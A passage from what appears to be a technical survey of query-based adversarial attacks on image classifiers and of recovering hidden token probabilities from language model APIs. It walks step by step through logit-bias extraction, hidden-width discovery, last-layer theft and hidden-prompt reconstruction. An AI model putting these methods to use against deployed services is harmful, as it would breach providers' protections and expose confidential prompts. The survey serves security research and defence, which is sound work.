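| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
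| Opt, targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

For both goals, HopSkipJump got closer in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000.

Sign-OPT's claim of 5 to 10 times fewer queries is also relative to these older attacks. On ResNet-50, its median distance fell below 3 in under 30,000 queries, while the others needed more than 200,000. Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, which appeared the same year, needed similar numbers of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with Sign-OPT sometimes ending slightly closer to the original.

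Xu and colleagues ran the widest comparison of later methods, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are average l2 distances on Inception-v4, which takes images 299 pixels wide. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that searches among coarser patterns, and the suffix S marks a version of ARS-OPT that does the same.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
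|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 79.00 | 32.95 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 27.53 | 16.28 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 58.31 | 18.00 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 24.02 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 15.37 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 17.23 | 12.32 |

ARS-OPT-S reached a targeted distance of 19.62 after 8,000 queries, about what HopSkipJump achieved in 20,000. For untargeted attacks, it needed 4,000 queries to beat HopSkipJump's result at 10,000. Both are reductions of about 2.5 times. Combined with the fourfold reduction from the Boundary Attack to HopSkipJump, this suggests that the number of queries needed without a substitute model has fallen roughly tenfold since 2017. The estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different networks, and one reports medians and the other averages.

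Momentum alone explains little of the untargeted gain. Plain ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 from 4,000 queries onwards, and the 2020 attack QEBA beat ARS-OPT-S at 10,000 queries. Momentum helped more on a Swin Transformer, where ARS-OPT reached an average untargeted distance of 7.21 after 10,000 queries, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT. For targeted attacks, the average distances were 12.99 for ARS-OPT and 25.27 for Sign-OPT.

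The best attack also depends on the network. Duwe, Münz and Hoos ran five untargeted attacks for 30,000 queries per image in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*. Their method, DACES, keeps a population of 23 candidate changes and breeds new ones from the best. It did best on ResNet-50 when they summed the distances over the whole run, while CGBA, a geometric attack, did worst there but best on a vision transformer. On the smaller images of CIFAR-100, DACES came third on average, although they say in the abstract that it had the best average performance on both datasets.

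Choosing the best of all five results for each ImageNet photograph gave an average distance of 1.44, and leaving out DACES raised this to 2.26. A provider who tests a model with a single attack may therefore overestimate how far images are from the model's decision boundary.

### Success within a fixed limit

For untargeted attacks with an l-infinity budget, label-only feedback is now a modest obstacle on ordinary networks. Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05, the budget used in the earlier score-based tests:

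| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% |

With a limit of 3,000 queries, DPAttack averaged 180, and half of its attacks succeeded within 39. Square Attack, which uses the scores, averaged 60 to 73 queries on ResNet-50 with the same limit. The image samples differ, but hiding every score seems to about triple the average number of queries an attacker needs, which would add roughly 30 cents per image at Clarifai's old price.

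CLIP, a larger and newer type of model that matches images with text, took more queries to fool. On one version of CLIP, DPAttack succeeded on 67.5% of photographs within 500 queries and 88.5% within 3,000. Xu and colleagues attacked another version and counted a success only if the squared change averaged less than 0.001 per value. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, and PARS-OPT with two substitutes on 78.8%. Against such models, a good substitute can help an attacker more than a better search method.

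In Liu and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump had a success rate of only 23.0% at 3,000 queries and did no better at 5,000. This doesn't fit its original results, in which the median l-infinity distance on ResNet-50 was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so well over half of the images should have been within 0.05 after 5,000 queries. Duwe and colleagues, using the original implementation, also found that HopSkipJump had the best ImageNet average of the four older attacks they ran. The large improvements over HopSkipJump in newer papers may partly reflect a poor run of the older attack.

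### Targeted attacks on a small budget

A targeted attack usually starts from an image of the target class, far from the original, and must keep that predicted label as it moves toward the original. Under an l-infinity norm, HopSkipJump's median targeted distance on ResNet-50 was 0.091 after 20,000 queries, so most attacks would have failed under a perturbation limit of 0.05. With access to full scores, Square Attack succeeded on every image within that limit, using 2,317 queries on average.

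*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents TEA, an attack designed to make fast progress in the first few hundred queries. TEA detects the edges in the photograph of the target class and moves the rest of the picture towards the original, since a model may still recognise the object by its outlines. It then does the same in small patches until 25 attempts in a row bring no improvement, and uses a version of CGBA for the remaining refinement. Across four networks, TEA took 251 queries on average to reduce the starting distance by 60%, compared with 845 for AHA, the next fastest method.

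A 60% reduction still leaves a change that people would easily notice. On ResNet-50, TEA's median l2 distance after 500 queries was 46.8, equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 31 on the 0–255 scale. After 2,500 queries, including the refinement, the median was 29.7. Any change within an l-infinity budget of 0.05 has an l2 norm of at most 19.4 in an image of this size, so at least half of these images were still outside the budget that Square Attack met in about as many queries. By 5,000 queries, TEA's lead over AHA had almost disappeared, with distances of 18.34 for TEA and 18.39 for AHA.

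An attacker with only a few hundred queries may therefore do better with a transferred example, if they have a good substitute model. Ilyas and colleagues tried another way to run targeted attacks with labels alone. They added noise to the input and estimated a score from how the labels changed.

### Robust models and unreliable labels

Adversarial training also hinders decision-boundary attacks. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet photographs against an adversarially trained WideResNet, compared with 97.5% against the ordinary ResNet-50. The attacks also differed less on the WideResNet, where RayS reached 44.5% and ADBA 45.0%. Duwe and colleagues found that the accumulated distances for DACES were 57% to 62% larger on three robust networks than on ordinary networks of the same design. Part of that increase comes from the robust networks' larger input images, because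 the l2 norm grows with the number of values.

A service could also make its labels unreliable near the boundary, for example by adding random noise inside the model. Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to work better under randomness than attacks that read scores, but they did not test this. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The sum of signed probes shrinks to 80% of its noise-free value on average, which the attacker can offset with about 56% more probes. The errors do more harm to binary search, because one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half, and the chance that ten answers in a row are correct is only 35%. Asking three times and taking the majority raises that chance to about 75% but triples the number of queries.

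## Query attacks that see only the top-k scores

An attacker who sees the top-k scores learns more than the label but less than the full prediction vector. Very few researchers have designed attacks for this setting, so it has to be understood partly by comparison with label-only and full-score attacks.

### The most that truncation can achieve

An attacker who receives the top-k scores also receives the predicted label, because it is the first entry in the list. They can run any label-only attack by ignoring the scores, and a longer list never takes that option away. The best possible success rates therefore have a fixed order. If S(Q) is the highest success rate that any attack can reach with Q queries, then

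S_label(Q) ≤ S_top-1(Q) ≤ S_top-2(Q) ≤ … ≤ S_full(Q)

Truncating the list of scores can't protect a model better than returning only the label does. Neither can rounding or distorting the scores, if the service still returns the correct label.

For untargeted attacks, this limit is low. DPAttack, the label-only attack from the previous section, fooled ResNet-50 on all 200 test photographs within 3,000 queries each, with an average of 180. The same attack would work on those photographs against a service that returned this network's top five scores, because the top-scoring class is the label the attack needs.

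The order holds for the best possible attacks, but not always for published ones. An inefficient attack that uses scores may need more queries than an efficient one that uses only labels. The query count of any top-k attack is therefore an upper limit on the number of queries an attacker with that feedback needs.

### Untargeted attacks with a single score

In an untargeted attack, the true class stays in first place until the attack succeeds, so its score is visible even at k = 1. Suppose a service returns only "tabby 0.641" for the cat photograph, and the attacker runs SimBA, which keeps each small change that lowers this score. In this example, every change they keep lowers the logit of "tabby" by 0.2 and raises that of "lynx" by 0.1:

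| Changes kept | Returned to the attacker | Second place, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tabby 0.641 | lynx 0.236 |
| 1 | tabby 0.578 | lynx 0.287 |
| 2 | tabby 0.511 | lynx 0.343 |
| 3 | tabby 0.444 | lynx 0.401 |
| 4 | lynx 0.461 | tabby 0.378 |

Untargeted SimBA reads only the score of the image's original class. At k = 1, the attacker sees that score until another class, such as "lynx", takes first place, which ends the attack. The average of 1,665 queries that Guo and colleagues measured on ResNet-50 would therefore have been the same at k = 1.

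If the probabilities sum to 1, the attacker also knows roughly how far the score has to fall. "Tabby" stays in first place while its probability is above 1/2, and has lost first place by the time its probability drops below 1/N, where N is the number of classes, because some other class must then have more than 1/N. If the scores don't sum to 1, these limits don't apply, but the attacker can still see whether each change lowered the score.

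Hiding the second score removes some useful information. Suppose one change lowers the logit of "tabby" from 4 to 3.8, and another leaves it at 4 but raises "fox" from 2 to 2.9. The first reduces the probability of "tabby" to 0.594 and the second to 0.569, so an attacker at k = 1 would prefer the second. But only the first brings the image closer to a wrong label, because it narrows the gap between "tabby" and the second-highest logit, "lynx", from 1 to 0.8. With k = 2, the attacker could compute this gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Untargeted Square Attack is designed to reduce this gap, so its results also apply to any service that returns at least the top two probabilities exactly.

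Some attackers need more than a changed label. If a filter blocks pictures of cats, turning "tabby" into "Persian cat" achieves nothing. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an early draft of their 2018 paper, handled this by minimising the highest score of any related label:

F(x) = max of the scores of all returned labels related to the true class

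This also works with a truncated list. If no related label appears in the list, the attacker has no scores left to lower, at least for anyone who relies on that list.

### Starting from the target class

A targeted attacker usually can't see the score they want to raise. On a model with 1,000 classes, a top-five list contains four wrong classes, so a random target class has a 0.4% chance of being on it. With ten scores the chance is 0.9%, and with 200 it is about 20%. An attacker who will accept any wrong class on the list can start from the original photograph and raise that class's score. For example, if k = 2 and the model returns scores for tabby and lynx, the attacker could use this method to make the model classify the tabby as a lynx, but not as a toaster, because the toaster score isn't visible.

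Ilyas and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a photograph of the target class and gradually turning it into the original:

1. Take an image that the model already assigns to the target class. Clip it so that every value is within ε₀ = 0.5 of the original photograph.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target class's score with NES, using 50 queries, and take a step that raises the score.
3. Reduce the permitted distance ε by 0.001 and clip the image again.
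4. Query the result. If the target class is still in the top k, keep the new image. If it is not, try smaller steps. If those fail too, undo the reduction and make the next one half as large.
5. Return to step 2 until ε reaches 0.05 and the target class is in first place.

Clipping makes the target photograph fade into the original as ε shrinks. If a pixel value is 0.2 in the original cat photograph and 0.9 in the target toaster photograph, clipping lowers it to 0.7 at the start, when ε is 0.5. The value can be no higher than 0.5 when ε reaches 0.3, and no higher than 0.25 at the end, when ε is 0.05. By then a person can no longer see the toaster, but the model still classifies the image as a toaster.

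The attacker needs a suitable starting image for each target class. The code that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) published as *limited blackbox attacks* prepares these images before the attack begins.

The two-value model from the earlier sections shows why the attack has to raise the score between reductions. The original image is (0.5, 0.5), which the model labels "tabby". The attacker wants the label "lynx" with no value changed by more than 0.1, and starts from a lynx image at (0.9, 0.9). For simplicity, both kinds of step have size 0.1, and the attacker ignores the score while "tabby" ranks first, as if there were many classes.

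| Action | Image | Permitted distance | Probability of "lynx" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.646 | lynx |
| Reduce the distance | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.550 | lynx |
| Reduce again, then undo | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.450 | tabby |
| Raise the score twice | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.731 | lynx |
| Reduce the distance | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.550 | lynx |
| Raise the score twice | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.731 | lynx |
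| Reduce the distance | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.550 | lynx |

Each reduction in distance lowers the "lynx" score, and an attacker who only reduced the distance would have got stuck at 0.3. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues developed at about the same time, also moves an image of the target class towards the original, but it has no score to raise, so it relies on random steps.

The paper's formula for the permitted distance contains a slip. It asks for the smallest ε at which the target class has a rank below k. The predicted label has rank 1, so no image could meet this condition at k = 1, the case that Ilyas and colleagues tested. The condition should be

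rank(t | x) ≤ k

where t is the target class. The pseudocode in the same paper correctly tests whether the class is in the top k. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, also print the condition with ≤ in their version of the method.

With a larger k, the target class can rank anywhere in the top k during the search, as long as it ranks first at the end. At k = 1, every image the attacker keeps already has the target label, so an attacker who runs out of queries still has a working image, although it differs from the original by more than they wanted.

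### Ranked labels without scores

Some services return several labels in order but no scores. The position of the target class then gives the attacker a rough measure of progress. With a list of k labels, it can be written as

R(x) = k + 1 − rank(t | x) if t is in the list, and 0 if it is not

A small change to the image usually leaves the whole order unchanged, so R alone has no useful gradient. Ilyas and colleagues therefore add random noise to the image and average R over many noisy copies:

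S(x) = E[R(x + μδ)]

Each entry of δ is a random number between −1 and 1, and μ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose a photo application returns three labels for each of four noisy copies, and "toaster" is third, missing, second and third. The values of R are 1, 0, 2 and 1, which average 1. If a small change to the image raises that average, the image has probably moved towards "toaster". The attacker can then use S in place of the missing score and run the attack for top-k feedback as before.

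When the model returns only one label, S is the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to the target class. Ilyas and colleagues describe it on their website as the percentage of similar images that the model classifies adversarially. Their paper defines R as k − rank, so at k = 1 a class in first place gets a value of 0. If the attacker also gives a missing class a value of 0, S is zero everywhere. Defining R as k + 1 − rank avoids this and keeps the same differences between places in the list.

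Ilyas and colleagues' averaging takes 2,500 queries per gradient estimate, with 50 noisy copies for each value of S and 50 values of S for each estimate. The result is still noisy. If about half of the copies get the target label, the share measured from 50 copies has a standard error of 0.07, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 0.10. Halving that error would take four times as many copies. If the image is well inside the target class's region, all the copies get the same label, and the attacker learns nothing about direction until the image is closer to the boundary.

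The later label-only attack HopSkipJump also estimates a gradient from labels, but it queries the model only once per random direction. A single label is very unreliable, but the errors largely average out over many directions. Ilyas and colleagues use 100 queries for each pair of opposite directions, mostly to measure a few directions more precisely.

Their noise is also too weak to survive in ordinary image files. At μ = 0.001, it changes each value by at most about a quarter of an 8-bit step, so saving a noisy copy of an 8-bit image would round it away. The attacker would need stronger noise against a service that accepts only 8-bit files.

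### Success rates, money and time

Ilyas and colleagues ran all three as targeted attacks on Inception-v3, again with ε = 0.05. They ran the two attacks with restricted feedback at k = 1, the hardest case. They used 1,000 images each for the full-score and top-score attacks but only 100 for the label-only attack, and kept each attack's settings the same for every image.

The table converts their median query counts into money and time. It uses two Clarifai prices per thousand queries, the earlier figure of $2.40 and the $1.20 that Du and colleagues quote. The times assume about nine queries per second, the speed at which Tramèr and colleagues queried Amazon's service.

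| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 | Cost at $1.20 per 1,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | $14 | 21 minutes |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | $60 | 1.5 hours |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | $3,240 | 3.4 days |

Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures: 11,650 queries with full scores, a 93.7% success rate with only the top score, and 2.8 million queries with only the label.

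Hiding all scores except the highest multiplied the cost of the attack by about 4.3, and hiding that score too multiplied it by another 54. A cost of $119 and an hour and a half would do little to deter an attacker who needs only one picture. The attacks could also run much faster, because the 50 or 2,500 queries for each gradient are independent and can run in parallel if the service allows it.

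The success rates differ less than the query counts. With only 100 images, the label-only attack's 90% success rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so its true rate may be no lower than the 93.6% for the attack that sees the top score. The attacks also seem to have had different query limits. Ilyas and colleagues say they stopped each attack after a million queries, but the median for the label-only attack is well above that.

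Much of the difference in the number of queries arises because the top-score attack has to reduce ε in rounds, while the full-score attack starts from the original photograph and skips this stage. At the published settings, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds. Each round uses 50 queries for the gradient and at least one to check the label, so the stage takes 22,950 queries even if every reduction succeeds at the first attempt. That is nearly half of the top-score attack's median. An attacker could save queries by trying larger reductions first.

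The label-only attack replaces each score with an average over 50 noisy copies, so it should need about 50 times as many queries, which explains the 54-fold increase. This ratio depends on how the attack substitutes for the score, so another label-only method could have a very different one.

### Ten scores or one

In their 2017 draft, Ilyas and colleagues gave the attacker the top ten of the 1,000 class probabilities. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of 1,000 images, using an average of 104,342 queries. With all 1,000 probabilities, it succeeded on 99.2% and used an average of 24,780 queries. Showing the attacker only ten scores therefore multiplied the average number of queries by 4.2, close to the 4.3-fold increase in the median at k = 1.

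The draft reports averages and the later paper reports medians, so the absolute numbers are not comparable. A few difficult images can raise an average greatly, which is probably why the full-score average of 24,780 is more than twice the later median of 11,550. The similar ratios still suggest that the other nine scores helped little. The attack reads only the target class's score and uses the rest of the list only to check that this class is still in it.

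A provider that returns only the top score instead of the top ten is unlikely to hinder this kind of attack much. The attacker needs more queries when the target class is missing from the scores returned for the original photograph, and on a model with many classes it is missing almost as often at k = 10 as at k = 1.

### Scores that do not sum to 1

Du and colleagues designed an attack for services that return only a few labels, with scores that don't sum to 1. Their attacker has no photograph of the target class and doesn't care what the final image looks like. This would be enough for someone who wants to get past a face recognition lock and has no picture of its owner, for example. The attack starts from a plain grey image:

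1. Query the grey image. If the service returns a label such as "non-object", lower that label's score until it drops out of the list.
2. Choose one of the labels that now appear in the list as the target.
3. Raise the target's score with NES, and shorten the step whenever the label would drop out of the top k.
4. Stop when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

The attacker only needs to know whether a score goes up or down, so it doesn't matter that the scores aren't probabilities. To save queries, Du and colleagues change a small square of the image, for example 64 by 64 pixels, and repeat the same change in tiles across the whole image.

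With full scores, Du and colleagues' attack made Inception-v3 classify the grey image as each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using an average of 1,701 queries. They report one trial with truncated scores on the same network, in which the service returned only the top 20 classes. The target class, "whistle", started in fifth place with a probability of 1.21% and took 10,820 queries to reach first place. That is about six times the full-score average, even though the attacker could see the target class from the start. Du and colleagues had to use small steps and weak noise to keep the class from dropping out of the list. Their usual Gaussian noise made slow, unsteady progress, so they replaced it with Laplace noise. One trial is not enough to estimate how many more queries truncation requires.

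These query counts are for attacks that start from a grey image, and they don't apply to attacks on photographs. A grey image contains no object that competes with the target class, which seems to lower the query count more than removing the limit on changes does. When Du and colleagues ran the full-score NES attack from the same grey image, it averaged 3,948 queries with the usual limit of 0.05 and 3,770 without it. The same method needed a median of 11,550 queries on photographs. Du and colleagues also used their own attack against two commercial services, including Clarifai's.

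### A label-only attack that beats the top-k attacks

Of the 164 attacks in the survey, only the one by Ilyas and colleagues is a top-k attack. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to truncated scores to find out whether ideas from better-studied settings would help. Like the earlier attack, their version starts from a random image of the target class and moves it towards the original, but it finds improvements by random search instead of estimating a gradient.

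The NES version reduces the permitted distance only after its loss passes a fixed threshold. The same rule made Square Attack less effective, so Suya and colleagues let the threshold change. It starts at 1, and the attack halves it after ten rounds in a row without a useful image at a smaller distance.

In one set of targeted attacks, the attacker saw only the top label and its score and could make at most 100,000 queries. The adapted Square Attack clearly outperformed the NES attack as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, a random search attack that keeps the target class in first place and ignores its score, did better than the adapted Square Attack over most of the query range.

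The size of SignFlip's lead is uncertain. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images within 10,000 queries and that their own attack, an adapted Square Attack, succeeded on over 30%, but they don't give the number of queries for the second figure. If it was also 10,000, the adapted Square Attack was ahead at that point and SignFlip was ahead at others. In their paper, they write that SignFlip "mostly" outperformed the adapted Square Attack, while in an online summary they write only that their attack fails to beat label-only attacks "in some settings".

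In 2018, the label-only attack needed 54 times as many queries as the attack that saw only the top score. A later label-only attack does better than that top-score attack, so much of the apparent protection from hiding the top score came from the weakness of the first label-only attack. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the later attack's full limit of 100,000 queries would cost $240 per image, compared with a median of $6,480 for the label-only attack in 2018.

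The smaller ratio of 4.3, between full scores and the top score, has also become less reliable, but in this case the gap between the known attacks has widened. Suya and colleagues report that full-score attacks almost always succeed within 10,000 queries, far above the 20% success rate for attacks that see only labels. Square Attack with full scores needed an average of 2,317 queries for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, about a twentieth of the 49,624 needed with one score in 2018. This comparison is rough because the networks differ and the 2018 figure is a median. Still, hiding most scores does seem to make targeted attacks considerably slower for attackers who rely on published methods.

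It is unknown how much of this gap would remain with a better top-k attack. The ordering argument implies that the best possible top-k attack performs between the best label-only attack and the best full-score attack, but that range is wide for targeted attacks.

### What the scores could add near the boundary

Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker might add the available scores to a label-only attack, although their preliminary experiments indicate that this is not straightforward. In principle, even two scores contain a lot of information once the image is close to the decision boundary, because the target class and its strongest rival are then the top two classes. The attacker can compute the difference between their logits from the two probabilities, and this difference is zero exactly at the boundary. Near the boundary, an attacker with k = 2 can therefore follow the same quantity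 as one with the full prediction vector.

The scores could shorten the search for the boundary. In the two-value model, the probability of "lynx" is 0.269 for the original at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.802 for the image at (0.7, 0.3), which gives logit differences of −1 and 1.4. If the difference changes evenly along the line between the two images, it reaches zero 1/2.4, or 41.7%, of the way along, at (0.583, 0.417), which is exactly on the boundary. This takes two queries, while a binary search needs about ten to get within a thousandth of the distance. A real network is not linear, so an attacker would have to correct the estimate with a few more queries.

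Scores help less with estimating directions. As the previous section explained, the label alone gives about 80% of the alignment with the true gradient that exact slopes would give along the same random directions. A label-only attack therefore loses less at the boundary than one might expect, which may partly explain why SignFlip did so well.

Newer attacks still mostly assume either the full prediction vector or the label alone. Even *GSBA^K*, the 2025 attack by Reza and colleagues with "top-K" in its title, uses every probability. The gap that Suya and colleagues identified seems to be largely open still, and the attack with the best measured results on a service that returns a few scores may still be one that ignores them.

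## Recovering probabilities that a language model's interface leaves out

In the image attacks described so far, the attacker had to work without the scores that a service withheld. Users of language models have recovered such scores exactly.

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). A large model may have 100,000 of them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Programming interfaces (APIs) often return only the few most likely tokens at each step, with the natural logarithms of their probabilities, called log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that step.

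Some interfaces also let the user change the logits. OpenAI's API has an option called logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the user chooses. The change is applied before the model selects the next token. Developers use it to ban or encourage particular words, but users could also use it to recover probabilities missing from the truncated output.

### Bringing a hidden token into the list

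Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently worked out the same method:

1. Send a prompt without any bias and note the most likely token, R, which serves as the reference.
2. Send the prompt again with a large bias B on a hidden token i, so that i enters the top k alongside R.
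3. Read the two log-probabilities, yᵢ and y_R, and compute the difference between the original logits:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

This works because yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log S and y_R = z_R − log S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. Subtracting y_R from yᵢ cancels the unknown log S. Carlini and colleagues print the equation with the sign of B reversed, but their definitions lead to the form above.

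Suppose a language model has only five tokens, with the same logits as the cat photograph in the first section, and its interface returns the top two log probabilities. Without a bias, the user sees "tabby" at −0.4445 and "lynx" at −1.4445. With a bias of 10 on "toaster", the user sees "toaster" at −0.0104 and "tabby" at −5.0104. "Toaster" is now 5 above "tabby", and subtracting the bias gives −5, the true difference between their logits of −1 and 4. The first query gave "tabby" a probability of e⁻⁰·⁴⁴⁴⁵, or 0.641, so the probability of "toaster" is 0.641 × e⁻⁵, or 0.0043.

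If the interface returns five log-probabilities, one is for the reference token, so each query gives the values for four new tokens. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for one prompt.

Both papers also describe a version without a reference token, which in theory needs only 20,000 queries. It relies on the share of probability left for the unbiased tokens, and a large bias makes that share almost zero, so rounding errors ruin the result. Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API gave different answers to identical queries, as if several slightly different copies of the model were answering. To tell four copies apart, they kept a second unbiased token in each list, which raised their estimate to about 133,000 queries.

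### Recovery from one score or none

Shortening the list further makes recovery slower but doesn't prevent it. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that returns only the top log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Lowering a hidden token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals the hidden probability:

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

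Here y and y′ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the change. In the five-token example, lowering "toaster" by 1 raises the probability of "tabby" from 0.6411 to 0.6429. From this rise, the user can calculate that "toaster" has a probability of 0.0043. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, the rise would be too small to measure reliably.

If the interface returns only the chosen token, the user can use binary search to find the smallest bias that makes it return a hidden token instead. Label-only image attacks find a decision boundary the same way. "Toaster" overtakes "tabby" at a bias of 5, which is the gap between their logits. A faster version changes the bias on many tokens at once. The returned token must have a biased logit at least as high as all the others, so one answer narrows the possible values of many logits.

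Carlini and colleagues measured how well these methods recover logits. In the table, "bits of precision" means the number of binary digits that agree with the true value, and the last column is the queries per token multiplied by 100,000.

| What the interface returns | Method | Queries per token | Bits of precision | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | One reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 | 25,000 |
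| Top five log-probabilities | No reference token | 0.64 | 11.5 | 64,000 |
| Top log-probability | Bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 100,000 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search | 10.0 | 7.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 | 370,000 |

Hiding every log-probability therefore multiplied the number of queries by about 15, compared with the best method for a list of five.

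### Why a few thousand logits can determine the rest

The last layer of a typical language model computes the logits as z = Wh. The hidden state h is a list of d numbers that summarises the text so far, and W is a fixed table of weights with d entries for each token. The model's hidden width, d, is usually far smaller than its vocabulary. Because W is fixed, the logit vectors can vary in at most d independent directions, so any of them can be written as a weighted sum of d suitable ones.

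Suppose d = 2 and a user has already recovered the full logit vectors for two prompts. For a third prompt, the user recovers only the first two logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabby | 4 | 1 | 7 (recovered) |
| lynx | 3 | 2 | 4 (recovered) |
| fox | 2 | 0 | 4 (calculated) |
| dog | 1 | 3 | −1 (calculated) |
| toaster | −1 | 5 | −7 (calculated) |

The third vector must be a times the first plus b times the second. The two recovered logits give 4a + b = 7 and 3a + 2b = 4, so a = 2 and b = −1. These values determine the other three logits.

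For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, a user who has already collected 4,096 independent vectors needs only 4,096 logits for each new prompt. At four logits per query, this takes 1,024 queries instead of 25,000. Finlayson and colleagues give a figure of about 800 because they assume five new logits per query. Collecting the vectors first takes 4,096 × 25,000, or about 102 million, queries, which they estimated would cost $512 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. This preparation saves queries only for someone who needs more than 4,096 vectors or can use a set someone else has published.

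### Measurements on OpenAI's models

A user can also use this structure to find the model's hidden width, which companies often keep secret. The user collects logit vectors for different prompts until each new vector is a linear combination of the earlier ones. The number of linearly independent vectors is then normally the width.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 to $2 each. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five numbers but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

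They also extracted the whole last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, in both cases up to an unknown d × d matrix that cannot be determined from the outputs. They estimated that the same extraction would cost $2,000 to $8,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did not attempt it. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and corrupted outputs would have inflated the measurement. But the width of babbage-002 is not a power of two, so the power-of-two pattern is weak evidence for 4,096.

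### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. A user on OpenAI's developer forum dated the change to 3 March 2024 and noticed that the bias still influenced which token the model chose (*Logit_bias does not work now*). Another user reported that the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five (*Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*).

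OpenAI was therefore showing more scores than before while making the hidden ones much harder to recover. The reference method no longer worked, because biasing a token did not add it to the list. The token-only methods could still work, but at 370,000 queries per vector, they would need about 1.5 billion queries to collect 4,096 vectors from a new model. OpenAI's API reference also lists the bias as a whole number. If the service enforces this, a binary search can narrow each gap between logits only to a range of width 1.

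Language model interfaces in 2026 differ in how much they reveal about token probabilities. According to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), many APIs for leading models expose the top 20 logits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, and so return no log-probabilities. OpenAI still offers logit bias on "supported Chat Completions models", according to one of its help pages.

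### Reconstructing prompts and other hidden information

Recovered log-probabilities can also expose a model's hidden prompt, such as a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from log-probabilities. Because the log-probabilities have a low-dimensional structure, the method needed only slightly more values per generated token than the target's hidden width. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would be about 4,600 values instead of 100,277.

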